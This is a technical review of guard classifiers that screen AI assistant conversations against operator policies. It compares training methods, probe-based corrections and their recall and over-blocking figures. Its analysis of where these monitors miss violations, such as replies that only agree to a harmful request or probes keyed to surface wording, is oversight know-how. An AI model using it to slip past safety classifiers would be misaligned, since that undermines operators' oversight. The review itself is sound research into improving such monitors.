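Liu and colleagues, who found that guard models perform worse relative to general models on unseen policies, also proposed a remedy called Augmented Policy Training. It takes the 24,096 training prompts in Aegis 2.0, labeled under a policy of 12 harm categories, and adds one copy of each prompt with an altered policy.

1. If the prompt is unsafe, a program deletes one to five categories at random but keeps at least one that the prompt violates. The label stays "unsafe". The program then renumbers the categories, so a question about drugs that violated category 5 may now violate category 3.
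2. If the prompt is safe, Claude 3.7 Sonnet picks the category that the prompt comes closest to violating and rewrites the definition so that the prompt becomes a violation. If no category is close, Claude writes a thirteenth. The label changes to "unsafe".
3. If Claude judges a safe prompt to be plainly harmless, it makes no edit. The program deletes categories instead, and the label stays "safe".
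4. The team fine-tunes a small language model on the originals and the copies together, 48,192 examples in all.

| Change to the policy | Copies | Original label | New label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories deleted | 12,206 | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Categories deleted | 4,138 | Safe | Safe |
| Definition edited | 2,964 | Safe | Unsafe |
| Category added | 4,788 | Safe | Unsafe |

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks whether it would be fine for humans to eat any animal. None of the policy's 12 categories covers this, so the original label is "safe". Claude adds a category on the ethical treatment of animals, which forbids advocating the consumption of endangered animals or pets but allows factual information about farming and hunting. The training set now contains the question twice, labeled "safe" under the original policy and "unsafe" under the expanded one.

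A model that ignores the policy does best by assigning a probability of 0.5 to both versions, which gives an average cross-entropy loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. A model that uses the policy can bring the loss on both close to zero.

The new labels can be wrong, as in the same example, where the added category forbids advocating something but the user only asked a question. Liu and colleagues inspected the topics of the 4,788 added categories, about 30% of which concern manipulation, but they report no error rate for the labels.

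The labels change only from safe to unsafe. Liu and colleagues explain that an unsafe prompt may violate several categories at once, so editing a policy until the prompt becomes safe is harder and more error-prone. This training suits an operator who wants to add clauses, but it doesn't teach the model to pass a prompt once the rule against it is removed. Llama Guard's original training had the opposite gap, because Inan and colleagues removed violated categories but never added a rule.

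### Where the extra recall comes from

The main test was FinancialRisk, the dataset with eight categories written for financial firms. The results below are for Llama-3.2-1B.

| Training | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard training | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on Aegis | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| The same, with duplicated data | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Categories shuffled | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
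| Categories deleted | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Guidelines edited | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Deletion and editing together | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.83 |

The full method raised recall from 0.55 to 0.78 and lowered precision from 0.99 to 0.90. Duplicating the data gave the model as many examples as the full method did but no new policies, and recall fell slightly, so the number of examples doesn't explain the gain.

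Editing alone produced a model that caught every violation but was wrong about half of what it flagged. Violations make up at most about 39% of FinancialRisk, so these figures imply that the model flagged at most about 64% of the allowed prompts, which is far too many to be useful. Liu and colleagues' statement that it flagged everything can't be quite right, because its precision would then be no higher than about 0.39.

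A likely cause is that every example with an edited policy in that training set was labeled "unsafe". A model can then learn that an unfamiliar policy means a violation, and every prompt in FinancialRisk comes with an unfamiliar policy. Adding deletion weakens this shortcut by supplying 4,138 safe prompts with altered policies. But 83% of the altered copies in the full training set are still unsafe, compared with 51% of the originals, so the model may still partly rely on the shortcut.

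In the other tests, recall barely moved on Aegis, whose policy the model was trained on (0.88 to 0.87). It rose on four datasets with different policies: from 0.83 to 0.92 on AILuminate, 0.62 to 0.78 on Do-Not-Answer, 0.94 to 0.99 on MedSafetyBench, and 0.60 to 0.77 on AIR-BENCH 2024, which draws on government regulations and company policies. All four contain only unsafe prompts, so a model that had simply become more likely to flag prompts under any new policy, without applying its clauses any better, would also improve on them.

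FinancialRisk does contain safe prompts, but its results don't show whether augmentation works better than lowering the ordinary model's cut-off either. If a little over a third of its prompts are violations, as the other models' scores suggest, the over-blocking rate rose from about 0.3% to about 5% with augmentation. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier, lowering the ordinary model's cut-off until it also over-blocked 5% would give a recall of about 0.89, compared with 0.78 from augmentation. The assumption is unreliable for error rates this small, and the result would reverse if the scores of violations were much more spread out than those of allowed prompts. Liu and colleagues could settle the question by comparing the two models at the same over-blocking rate.

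The results for naming the violated category are better evidence that the model uses the policy, because lowering a cut-off makes a model flag more prompts but doesn't help it choose between eight financial rules. After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama-3.2-1B flagged over half of the financial violations but almost never named the right category (F1 of 0.02). After augmentation, F1 was 0.39 and precision had risen from 0.02 to 0.47.

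The impartiality rule has no counterpart in Aegis. The ordinary model missed 92% of violations of this rule, and the augmented model missed 45%. In the paper's breakdown, the rule also accounts for 43 of the augmented model's 59 false positives, while the ordinary model had four false positives in total. The augmented model seems to have learned the rule from the policy text and applied it somewhat too widely.

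Gemma-2-2B gained less. Its recall on FinancialRisk rose from 0.61 after ordinary fine-tuning to 0.81 after augmentation, but precision fell from 0.97 to 0.80. The resulting F1 of 0.80 mostly restored what ordinary fine-tuning had lost, as Gemma without any guard training scored 0.81. On Do-Not-Answer, ordinary fine-tuning had lowered recall from 0.74 to 0.64, and augmentation lowered it further to 0.57.

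FinancialRisk is also not completely unseen. Liu and colleagues used 800 prompts from the same dataset to validate their models during development. Their instructions to Claude mention financial services as an area a new category might cover, so some of the generated rules may resemble the test rules.

### Labels that change in both directions

*SingGuard* describes a broader version of the same idea. The team edits a rule by widening or narrowing it, adding an exemption, or changing the evidence or intent it requires. They also use a language model to write new rules, such as a restriction on certain legal claims. They then relabel each item under the edited policy, and its label may change between safe and unsafe in either direction or stay the same. Other models check that the rule is general and applies to the item, and the team revises or discards examples that fail.

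After fine-tuning on these examples, the model goes through reinforcement learning. It generates several answers to each example, and training favours those with higher rewards. A correct verdict earns 0.8, and the correct rule earns another 0.2. The team biased this stage towards examples with new and edited rules.

The test has four kinds of examples, with 500 of each. If an example was originally labeled "unsafe", the test policy leaves out the default rule that the content broke. "Unsafe" is therefore correct only if a newly written rule applies. The paper reports accuracy, which the table converts into the share of examples flagged.

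| Original label | Does a new rule apply? | Correct verdict | Flagged by Qwen3-VL-8B | Flagged by SingGuard, slow mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Yes | Unsafe | 52.4% | 75.8% |
| Unsafe | No | Safe | 26.2% | 27.8% |
| Safe | Yes | Unsafe | 38.0% | 57.0% |
| Safe | No | Safe | 5.6% | 8.4% |

SingGuard caught 76% of violations of new rules when the content was already unsafe under the default policy, but only 57% when it was safe under that policy. The 57% figure is more relevant to a commitment-to-assist clause if the original labellers marked responses that merely agreed to help as safe.

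A matching rule seems to affect SingGuard's verdicts about equally whether the content was originally safe or unsafe. It raises the flagged share by 48 points for originally unsafe content (from 27.8% to 75.8%) and by 49 points for originally safe content (from 8.4% to 57.0%). For Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model, the increases are only 26 and 32 points. SingGuard therefore responds much more strongly to the rules, but the content's original classification still shifts the flagged share by about 19 points whether or not a rule applies. This comparison is approximate because the four groups may contain different items.

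Classifiers can also over-block by continuing to enforce a rule that has been removed from the policy. SingGuard still flagged 28% of the originally unsafe items after the relevant rule was removed, slightly more than Qwen3-VL-8B, even though SingGuard's training included such cases.

These results come from the slow mode, which checks the rules one by one in writing and takes 7.28 seconds per item. The fast mode takes 0.43 seconds and catches 54% of violations on originally safe content, so most of the improvement doesn't depend on written reasoning at run time.

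The test rules don't duplicate the default taxonomy, but some may be close to rules the model was trained on. Language models generated both the test rules and the new rules used in training, by similar procedures, and the paper doesn't describe a separation between the two sets.

### Training on thousands of business rules

For DynaGuard, Hoover and colleagues used a wide variety of rules instead of changing the labels on fixed content. Writers produced about 500 detailed rules on subjects such as discounts, returns and medical privacy, and language models expanded these to 5,000. The team combined the rules into about 40,000 policies and generated conversations between users and company chatbots for them. GPT-4o judged each conversation against one rule at a time. People checked 743 of the harder training examples and agreed with 92.6% of the labels.

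This split is stricter because no individual rule appears in both training and test. On the 543 test examples, DynaGuard-8B reached an F1 of 73.1%, compared with 60.7% for Qwen3-8B, the general model it was trained from.

An experiment on the smaller Qwen3-4B isolates the effect of the training data by training both versions on the same number of examples with the same procedure.

| Training data | F1 on WildGuard's test set | F1 on new business rules |
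|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0% | 26.7% |
| Conventional safety data | 79.6% | 33.3% |
| Business-rule policies | 68.0% | 75.4% |

Training on conventional safety data made the model good at detecting familiar harms but raised its score on new rules by less than seven points. Training on the business rules raised that score by nearly 49 points. It also raised the model's WildGuard score by 27 points, although the business rules include no standard list of harms, so practice at applying policies carries over to some extent from one subject to another.

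Hoover and colleagues also trained a version on the business rules with labels alone, without reasoning traces or reinforcement learning. It did just as well on new rules (75.9%) but worse on WildGuard (53.2%). In this comparison, performance on new rules depended on having labels for many different policies, and the reasoning traces and reinforcement learning helped only with the transfer to safety.

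A high F1 on new rules doesn't prove that a model's verdicts follow those rules closely. The test's compliant and violating conversations were written for a given policy, whereas a counterfactual policy test keeps the conversation and changes the policy. A model that makes little use of the policy may still flag a chatbot for giving in after a user has pressed it three times. This would help explain why DynaGuard-8B usually kept its "unsafe" verdict after Li and colleagues removed the violated rule.

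### Rewarding the model for naming the rule

A classifier can return the right verdict for the wrong reason. One way to discourage this is to require the model to name the rule as well. *GSPR* does so with a reward that, for a concise and correctly formatted answer, is

reward = 0.55 × (verdict correct) + 0.45 × (category correct),

where each bracket is 1 or 0. An answer in the wrong format gets nothing, and an overlong one gets half.

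The model generates five answers to each example, and training makes an answer more likely to the extent that its reward exceeds the average of the five. Suppose two answers are fully right, two have the right verdict but the wrong category, and one is wrong on both. The rewards are 1, 1, 0.55, 0.55 and 0, which average 0.62. Training then makes the first two answers more likely (+0.38) and the next two slightly less likely (−0.07), even though their verdicts are correct.

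*GSPR* draws its training data from 19 taxonomies with 167 categories in total. Each prompt lists only a sample of the relevant taxonomy's categories, but always includes any that the example violates. An example's verdict therefore stays the same whichever sample is listed, so this training does less than Augmented Policy Training to make the model base its verdict on the policy. The model does still need the list to name the violated category.

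*GSPR* used four held-out datasets, but most of their categories, such as hate, self-harm and violent crime, are familiar from the training taxonomies. Guard training raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy from 92.7% to 93.1% on verdicts and from 76.5% to 79.9% on categories. The older Qwen2.5-7B gained more on verdicts, rising from 86.9% to 92.8%.

The average hides a drop in recall on one of the four datasets, which tests responses to the questions in Do-Not-Answer. Only 85 of the 939 responses are unsafe, so a classifier that passed everything would be 91% accurate. Training raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 90.8% to 92.3%, but the F1 scores imply that its recall fell from about 47% to about 38%. Accuracy rose because the trained model wrongly blocked fewer responses, even though it missed more of the harmful ones.

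Adding a reward for naming the category did not improve verdict accuracy. Qwen3-8B trained with rewards for the verdict alone got 93.0% of verdicts and 72.2% of categories right. With the category reward added, it got 92.1% and 77.9%. Naming the rule helps an operator measure recall for each clause, but these results don't suggest that it improves enforcement.

Li and colleagues' guard, Latent Policy Guardrail (LPG), also has to identify the violated rules. It outperforms DynaGuard-4B on the edited version of DynaBench, which is better evidence of rule-following than *GSPR*'s averages because the policy edits change some of the correct verdicts. But the edits only remove rules, so the result provides little evidence about added clauses. LPG also differs from DynaGuard-4B in other ways, such as its internal reasoning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having to identify the rules.

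The table compares the five approaches.

| Guard | What training varies | Held-out test | Main result | How new the rules are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B with Augmented Policy Training | Categories deleted, edited or added; many safe labels become unsafe | FinancialRisk, 2,333 prompts | Recall 0.78, against 0.55 after ordinary fine-tuning | New subjects, but similar prompts guided development |
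| SingGuard, slow mode | Rules edited or added; labels change both ways | 2,000 examples with generated rules | 57% of violations caught on formerly safe content, against 38% for Qwen3-VL-8B | Outside the default taxonomy; may resemble training rules |
| DynaGuard-8B | Some 40,000 policies | 543 conversations | F1 of 73.1%, against 60.7% for Qwen3-8B | No rule shared with training |
| GSPR on Qwen3-8B | Categories listed in the prompt; verdicts never change | Four safety datasets | Accuracy of 93.1%, against 92.7% without guard training | Mostly familiar harms |
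| LPG | Model must identify violated rules | DynaBench with rules reordered or deleted | Accuracy of 72.2%, against 59.5% for DynaGuard-4B | Tests deletion, not addition |

### Reading the policy without specialised training

An operator could also skip guard training and give the policy to a general reasoning model. This avoids training the model on labels from an old safety policy that could interfere with how it applies the new one, although its other training may have included such labels.

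In *SingGuard*'s test, the general reasoning model Qwen3-32B-Thinking caught 52% of violations on originally safe content, five percentage points fewer than SingGuard. Its average accuracy over the four groups was 70.9%, compared with SingGuard's 74.2%. In Hoover and colleagues' test of new business rules, GPT-4o-mini had an F1 of 70.1%, three points below DynaGuard-8B. The specially trained guards did better in both tests, but their own developers built those tests.

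OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard falls between the two because it is a specialised model designed to apply whatever policy the operator supplies. *GSPR* reports that the 20-billion-parameter version was 89.0% accurate on its four held-out datasets, compared with 92.7% for the much smaller Qwen3-8B. Most of the difference comes from the responses in Do-Not-Answer, where the scores imply that gpt-oss-safeguard wrongly blocked about 18% of the allowed responses and Qwen3-8B about 5%. gpt-oss-safeguard also caught slightly more of the harmful responses (52% against 47%). These datasets are a poor test of the model's main purpose because they mainly contain familiar harms, and the prompt format may not have suited it.

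Speed may determine which model many operators choose. A model that writes out its reasoning for several seconds would delay every reply in a live chat, but it can check a sample of conversations or the cases that a faster guard model classifies with low confidence.

### Data for a clause about agreeing to help

Liu and colleagues trained and tested only on prompts, so their models could not learn a commitment-to-assist clause, which depends on the reply. The method would extend fairly easily to replies. A training example would pair a harmful request with a reply that agrees to help but gives no harmful content. The example would appear twice, labelled "safe" under a content-only policy and "unsafe" under the same policy with the clause added.

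Some of the labels already exist. Hoover and colleagues turned older datasets into policy examples by writing rules to match their labels, including WildGuard's refusal labels. A developer could similarly label every WildGuard exchange with a harmful request and no refusal as a violation of the clause. But most of these replies probably contain harmful content, so they also violate a content-only policy, and a classifier wouldn't learn to distinguish the two policies from them. The developer would still have to write, or generate with a language model, replies that only agree to the request and replies that agree but continue with harmless text. The wording of the agreements should vary, since an assistant can also agree by saying "Leave it with me" or by asking when the user would like to start.

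The training set also needs replies that the clause allows. If every harmful request shown with the clause is paired with an agreement to help, the model can fit the data perfectly without using the replies. Once deployed, it would block an assistant's refusal to help with a burglary. If there are as many refusals as agreements, the request alone no longer predicts the label, so the model has to use the reply.

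The allowed examples should include safe redirections, such as a reply that opens with "Sure" and then explains how to call a locksmith for one's own front door. This reply sounds like an agreement but doesn't accept the harmful request. If all the allowed examples are blunt refusals, the model can tell them from the blocked examples by their first few words, and it will block redirections. The set should also include many agreements to harmless requests, because these make up most of an assistant's traffic.

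Allowed examples can also help keep a model from learning to answer "unsafe" whenever the policy contains the clause, which may happen if the clause appears in training only alongside violations. The failure of guideline editing on its own illustrates this risk. Refusals, redirections and harmless agreements should therefore appear both with the clause and without it.

SingGuard's training comes closest to this. Its data include refusals and what the paper calls helpful safe completions, and its instructions count a reply as unsafe if it seems harmless alone but "assists violations" in context. *SingGuard* also lists "unsafe confirmation" among the things a response check should catch. It doesn't define the phrase, which could mean agreeing to a harmful request or endorsing a harmful belief. It also reports no separate recall for such replies.

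Training a classifier on these examples would make the commitment-to-assist clause a trained clause. Good recall on it would show that the labels worked, but not that the classifier could enforce the next clause its operator adds. To test that, a developer could leave this clause out and train on others that also set a threshold within a familiar subject, such as a rule against promising a refund as opposed to issuing one, or against attempting a forbidden operation as opposed to completing it. The commitment-to-assist clause would then first appear in the test, on replies that the training labels had marked "safe".

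## Correcting a frozen classifier with probes

An operator may be unable to retrain a classifier, or may not want to risk making it worse at detecting harms it already catches. Sandoval and Topcu keep the classifier's weights frozen and train probes, which are small classifiers that read another model's internal activations, to find the verdicts that are probably wrong. They call the method Regime-Conditional Verification, where a regime is the set of exchanges that received the same verdict, safe or unsafe. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the method raised recall on the commitment-to-assist clause almost to the level of the trained clauses. Most of that improvement has little to do with the clause itself, and over-blocking also increased.

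### From hidden state to corrected verdict

The correction has four steps.

1. The classifier gives its usual verdict, and the operator saves the hidden state behind it. This is the list of several thousand numbers in the final layer from which the classifier computes the verdict.
2. Safe verdicts go to one probe and unsafe verdicts to another. Each probe is a logistic regression, which multiplies every number by a learned weight and adds up the results.
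3. A calibration map turns the total into the probability that the verdict is correct. Among verdicts that get a probability of 0.7, about 70% should agree with the policy judge.
4. If the probability is below 0.5, the system reverses the verdict.

Suppose a user asks for help breaking into a flat, the assistant replies "Sure, I can help with that", and Llama-Guard-3 labels the exchange safe. If the safe-verdict probe gives that verdict a 0.3 probability of being correct, the system blocks the exchange. If the assistant had refused, the probe should give the safe verdict a high probability of being correct, and the system would let the exchange through.

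The hidden state may contain information that the classifier's verdict doesn't reflect. All three classifiers began as general language models, and fine-tuning changed how they classify text more than how they represent it. A classifier that learned to pass replies that agree to a request but contain no harmful content may therefore still represent the assistant's agreement. The probe can use this information only if the hidden state still contains it.

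The probes need labels to learn which facts matter. In each random split, Sandoval and Topcu trained the probes on 45% of the exchanges and calibrated them on another 35%. Together, these steps used about 13,100 labels from GPT-5-Nano on PKU-SafeRLHF and about 9,400 on WildGuardMix. The labels follow the full policy, so the probes are trained on the added clause, although the classifier underneath is not. The experiment therefore tests whether an old classifier's hidden state can support a new rule when labels for that rule exist, but not what would happen without them.

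The probes also don't take the policy as input, so an operator who edits a clause has to relabel exchanges and refit the probes. A classifier that does take the policy as input needs only the new text.

The operator must also be able to read the hidden state, which usually means hosting the classifier herself, because API providers typically return only a verdict and perhaps a confidence score. Probing takes little compute. Extracting the hidden states of all three classifiers took about an hour and a half on a GPU, and the probes run on an ordinary CPU.

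### Why each verdict gets its own probe

A safe verdict is wrong only when the classifier missed a violation, and an unsafe verdict is wrong only when the classifier blocked something the policy allows. Evidence of a violation, such as signs that the assistant accepted a harmful request, therefore makes a safe verdict less likely to be correct and an unsafe verdict more likely to be correct.

A single calibration map for both verdicts runs into trouble even if the score beneath it is good. At a given score, let *w* be the share of exchanges with a safe verdict, *q*ₛ the share of those safe verdicts that are correct, and *q*ᵤ the same share for unsafe verdicts. The best single map assigns the probability

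*m* = *w* *q*ₛ + (1 − *w*) *q*ᵤ.

Its error on unsafe verdicts is

*m* − *q*ᵤ = *w* (*q*ₛ − *q*ᵤ),

and its error on safe verdicts is (1 − *w*)(*q*ᵤ − *q*ₛ). For example, suppose that at some score 80% of the verdicts are safe and 90% of those are correct, while only 40% of the unsafe verdicts are correct. The single map gives every verdict a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 0.80. This is slightly too low for the safe verdicts and twice the true figure for the unsafe ones. The system should reverse those unsafe verdicts, since most are wrong, but it keeps them because 0.80 is above 0.5. The rarer verdict suffers most, because the common one dominates the average.

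Separate calibration maps fix this error, but they still rely on a shared linear probe, which weights the hidden state's numbers in one fixed way. A map can stretch, shift or even invert the probe's score, but it can't change which features went into it. This is a deeper problem because the features that show the classifier missed a promise to help with a burglary may differ from those that show a question about killing a Python process is harmless.

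The ablation suggests that this second limitation matters much more. For Beaver on PKU-SafeRLHF, adherence was 0.867 with one probe and one calibration map, 0.889 with one probe and two maps, and 0.920 with two probes. Across all classifiers and datasets, two probes beat one in all 60 paired comparisons, by average margins of 0.8 to 5.3 points when calibration was shared. With two probes, giving each its own calibration map changed average adherence by less than 0.03 points, so the calibration identity, though correct, explains little of the measured benefit.

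The shared probe is also a rather weak baseline. It has to predict whether the classifier is correct, so the same evidence counts towards correctness in some exchanges and against it in others. A single probe trained to predict the judge's verdict directly would avoid that conflict. It would also be a natural comparison, because reversing the classifier's verdict when its probability of being correct is below 0.5 amounts to issuing the more probable verdict. The routing ablation compares only probes that predict correctness, so it doesn't show that two probes are better than this simpler design.

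### Recall on the added clause

On PKU-SafeRLHF, correction brought each content-trained classifier's recall on the commitment-to-assist clause to within 1.8 points of its recall on its trained clauses, from a gap of about twelve points. On WildGuardMix, recall on the clause also rose for Llama-Guard-3 and Beaver, but a gap remained. WildGuard, which already caught 91% of the clause's violations on PKU-SafeRLHF, gained only 0.3 points.

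Sandoval and Topcu report that recall on the added clause after correction differs by 1.8 points from recall on the trained clauses, but they don't make clear whether the trained-clause recall was measured before or after correction. If about half the PKU-SafeRLHF exchanges are violations, Llama-Guard-3's adherence and over-blocking rate imply an overall recall of about 0.78, which would fit recalls of 0.82 on trained clauses and 0.70 on the added one. The correction caught 70% of the violations that Llama-Guard-3 had missed, which would raise recall on the added clause to about 0.91. That is nine points above the original recall on trained clauses, so the 1.8-point comparison must be with their recall after correction, which has also risen.

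This matters because a correction can narrow the gap without doing anything special for the clause. Let *r* be recall before correction and *c* the caught share, meaning the share of missed violations that the correction flags. If the correction reverses no correct flags, then

new recall = *r* + *c*(1 − *r*),

so the share of violations still missed is (1 − *c*)(1 − *r*). Now apply the same caught share to trained clauses with recall *r*ₜ and an added clause with recall *r*ₐ. The difference between their new recalls is

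(1 − *c*)(*r*ₜ − *r*ₐ).

The gap shrinks to 1 − *c* of its former size. The added clause gains more points only because the classifier had missed more violations of that clause.

If the probe caught missed violations at its overall rate on both sides of the gap, a twelve-point gap would shrink to 3.6 points for Llama-Guard-3 and 2.3 points for Beaver. So most of the reported improvement on PKU-SafeRLHF comes from catching missed violations in general.

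Sandoval and Topcu reach the same conclusion. Among violations the classifier missed, they compare the share the probe catches for the clause with the share it catches for clauses the classifier was trained to enforce.

| Classifier | Dataset | Extra caught share on the added clause | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver | PKU-SafeRLHF | +0.9 points | −1.7 to +3.5 |
| Llama-Guard-3 | PKU-SafeRLHF | +7.1 points | +5.2 to +9.0 |
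| Beaver | WildGuardMix | +2.0 points | −2.2 to +6.2 |
| Llama-Guard-3 | WildGuardMix | −8.9 points | −18.7 to +0.9 |

Only Llama-Guard-3 on PKU-SafeRLHF shows a clear extra gain for the clause. With the illustrative recalls above, that gain would reduce the remaining gap from 3.6 points to about 1.8, which matches the reported result. The same classifier's estimate on WildGuardMix has the opposite sign. The ten splits behind these intervals overlap, so the intervals are probably too narrow.

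The probes caught about the same share of missed violations of the new clause as of other missed violations. An operator who had labelled examples of both would want this result, even without an extra gain on the new clause. But if the clause set consists mostly of full harmful answers, the similar shares are little evidence of how well the probes catch replies that only agree to a harmful request.

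The correction caught 55% of Beaver's missed violations on WildGuardMix and 35% of Llama-Guard-3's. If it caught the same share whichever clause was violated, 45% of Beaver's original gap and 65% of Llama-Guard-3's would remain, so the remaining gap on WildGuardMix also needs no special explanation.

WildGuard's result is less simple than "no gain" suggests. On PKU-SafeRLHF the correction caught 38% of the violations it had missed. Applied to the 9% of clause violations that WildGuard missed, that share would add about 3.4 points of recall, not 0.3. The likely reason is that the correction also reversed some correct flags. If it reverses a share *d* of them, new recall becomes

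(1 − *d*)*r* + *c*(1 − *r*),

and a *d* of about 3.4% would cancel nearly all the gain. Such reversals are plausible because WildGuard over-blocked far more than the other classifiers on this dataset, and the correction removed almost half of that over-blocking. A few correct flags apparently went with it.

WildGuard's over-blocking rate also partly resolves the earlier doubt about its recall of 0.91. If half the exchanges are violations, its overall recall was about 0.93. Unless the clause set contains a very large share of all violations, WildGuard caught the clause's violations only a few points less often than other violations.

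### Over-blocking and the rate of violations

The next table gives the results for all violations together. The last column is an estimate from the adherence and over-blocking figures, assuming that violations make up half the exchanges in PKU-SafeRLHF and 18% of those in WildGuardMix.

| Dataset | Classifier | Adherence, before and after | Over-blocking, before and after | Caught share | Safe verdicts that were wrong |
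|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama-Guard-3 | 0.864, 0.926 | 0.049, 0.080 | 0.703 | 19% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | WildGuard | 0.906, 0.932 | 0.120, 0.067 | 0.383 | 7% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Beaver | 0.787, 0.920 | 0.018, 0.088 | 0.806 | 29% |
| WildGuardMix | Llama-Guard-3 | 0.923, 0.943 | 0.041, 0.026 | 0.346 | 5% |
| WildGuardMix | WildGuard | 0.932, 0.945 | 0.038, 0.026 | 0.291 | 4% |
| WildGuardMix | Beaver | 0.898, 0.933 | 0.005, 0.028 | 0.546 | 11% |

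Adherence rose in all six cases, but over-blocking also rose in three of them. Beaver's over-blocking rate on PKU-SafeRLHF went up almost fivefold. The two largest gains in caught violations, for Beaver and Llama-Guard-3 on PKU-SafeRLHF, came with the two largest increases in over-blocking.

On PKU-SafeRLHF, the three classifiers had estimated recalls of 0.78, 0.93 and 0.59 before correction, in the order of the table. Afterwards all three were about 0.93, with over-blocking between 7% and 9%. It looks as if the operator had trained three similar new classifiers on the judge's labels, with the old verdicts making little difference.

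The caught share follows the last column exactly, from highest where many safe verdicts were wrong to lowest where few were. One reason may be that the probe had more mistakes to learn from. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the training data for Llama-Guard-3's safe-verdict probe would have contained about 800 missed violations, compared with about 230 on WildGuardMix. Another reason is that a calibrated probe reverses a verdict only if the verdict is more likely wrong than right, so it needs stronger evidence when mistakes are rare.

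AUROC helps to separate these explanations. For these probes, it is the probability that a randomly chosen correct verdict scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Llama-Guard-3's probe had nearly the same AUROC on the two datasets (0.950 and 0.944) but caught twice the share of missed violations on PKU-SafeRLHF, which points to the mechanical explanation. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier, a calibrated probe with an AUROC of 0.95 would catch 71% of missed violations if one safe verdict in five is wrong, 46% if one in twenty is, and 21% if one in a hundred is.

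An operator whose users rarely ask for anything harmful should therefore expect the share of violations caught at the default threshold to be much lower than 0.7. She can catch more by raising the threshold, for example by reversing any safe verdict whose probability of being correct is below 0.8, but this also blocks more exchanges that the policy allows.

Keeping probes calibrated on a balanced dataset would be worse than recalibrating them on ordinary traffic. In 1,000 exchanges like those in PKU-SafeRLHF, the correction of Llama-Guard-3 catches about 78 extra violations and blocks about 16 extra allowed exchanges. If the same rates held for 10,000 exchanges with only 100 violations, the correction would catch about 16 extra violations and block about 307 extra allowed exchanges. Recalibrating would avoid many of these extra blocks, but the correction would catch a smaller share of violations.

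These over-blocking rates are averages over all kinds of allowed exchanges in the dataset. They could hide a high rate on refusals of harmful requests or on agreements to harmless ones, which are the most relevant allowed exchanges for the commitment-to-assist clause.

### Agreement with labels the probes never saw

The probes learn from GPT-5-Nano, so the corrected verdicts could agree with it more partly because the probes learned its mistakes. To check this, Sandoval and Topcu scored the same verdicts against each dataset's original labels, which the probes had not used.

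| Dataset | Classifier | Agreement with the dataset's labels, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama-Guard-3 | 0.892 | 0.922 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | WildGuard | 0.917 | 0.923 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Beaver | 0.813 | 0.916 |
| WildGuardMix | Llama-Guard-3 | 0.950 | 0.946 |
| WildGuardMix | WildGuard | 0.987 | 0.957 |
| WildGuardMix | Beaver | 0.903 | 0.938 |

Agreement rose in four cases and fell in two. It fell most for WildGuard on WildGuardMix. WildGuard already matched these labels almost perfectly, so a correction that moves its verdicts towards the judge has to move them away from the labels.

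Comparing the two sets of scores shows where each gain came from. On exchanges where the judge and the labels agree, a change that is right by one is right by the other. On disputed exchanges, every gain by the judge's standard is a loss by the labels'. The net gain on undisputed exchanges is therefore half the sum of the two changes:

undisputed gain = (change against the judge + change against the labels) / 2.

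For Llama-Guard-3 on PKU-SafeRLHF, this is (6.2 + 3.1) / 2, or about 4.7 points, so three-quarters of the total 6.2-point gain is an improvement by either standard. For WildGuard on WildGuardMix, it is (1.3 − 2.9) / 2, or about −0.8 points, so its whole gain came from disputed exchanges, and the correction made it slightly worse on the rest.

The disputed changes are improvements if the judge differs from the labels because of the new clause, but not if the correction reproduces GPT-5-Nano's mistakes. An operator could tell which is the case by reading a sample of the disputed exchanges whose verdicts changed. This would be worth doing before turning on the correction for a classifier that already performs well.

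### Could something simpler do the same job?

A much simpler remedy is to move the classifier's cut-off. Sandoval and Topcu in effect tested this by giving the probes the classifier's confidence score instead of the hidden state. With only one number as input, the safe-verdict probe can do little more than reverse the verdicts scored closest to "unsafe", which is the same as lowering the cut-off.

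| Classifier | Dataset | Caught share, hidden state | Caught share, confidence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard-3 | PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.703 | 0.224 |
| WildGuard | PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.383 | 0.059 |
| Beaver | PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.806 | 0.699 |
| Llama-Guard-3 | WildGuardMix | 0.346 | 0.099 |
| WildGuard | WildGuardMix | 0.291 | 0.031 |
| Beaver | WildGuardMix | 0.546 | 0.445 |

On PKU-SafeRLHF, a better cut-off on Beaver's score alone raised its adherence from 0.787 to 0.886, about three-quarters of the full gain. Beaver's blind spot on the added clause may therefore come largely from a cut-off that suited a different policy. An operator with only API access to such a classifier could get much of the improvement if the provider returns a score.

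For Llama-Guard-3, however, correcting with the score raised adherence only from 0.864 to 0.876, compared with 0.926 with the hidden state. The hidden state caught three times as many missed violations at roughly the same over-blocking rate, so willingness to block alone doesn't explain the difference. The over-blocking rate was 8.0% with the hidden state, and the figures imply about 8% with the score, assuming that the correction reversed almost no correct flags. Llama-Guard-3 confidently classifies many of these violations as safe, and no reasonable change in the cut-off would catch them.

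Sandoval and Topcu also tried a small neural network and gradient-boosted trees, which can learn more complicated rules than a linear probe's weighted sum, but neither helped. When all the probes had separate models for the two verdicts, the linear probe had the highest average AUROC for every classifier on PKU-SafeRLHF.

### Surface patterns

A probe on hidden states might still learn shallow features. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue that probes for malicious prompts mostly learn phrasing and alarming words instead of harmfulness. They trained probes on the final hidden states of seven language models to separate harmful prompts from ordinary ones. Accuracy was nearly perfect on new prompts from the same datasets but fell sharply on prompts from other datasets.

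A probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was 99.5% accurate on held-out prompts from its own training sources but detected only 29.0% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench and 41.7% of those in AdvBench. On the 70-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on a different set of harmful prompts flagged only 0.5% of HarmBench, compared with about 5% of the harmless prompts in the Dolly dataset.

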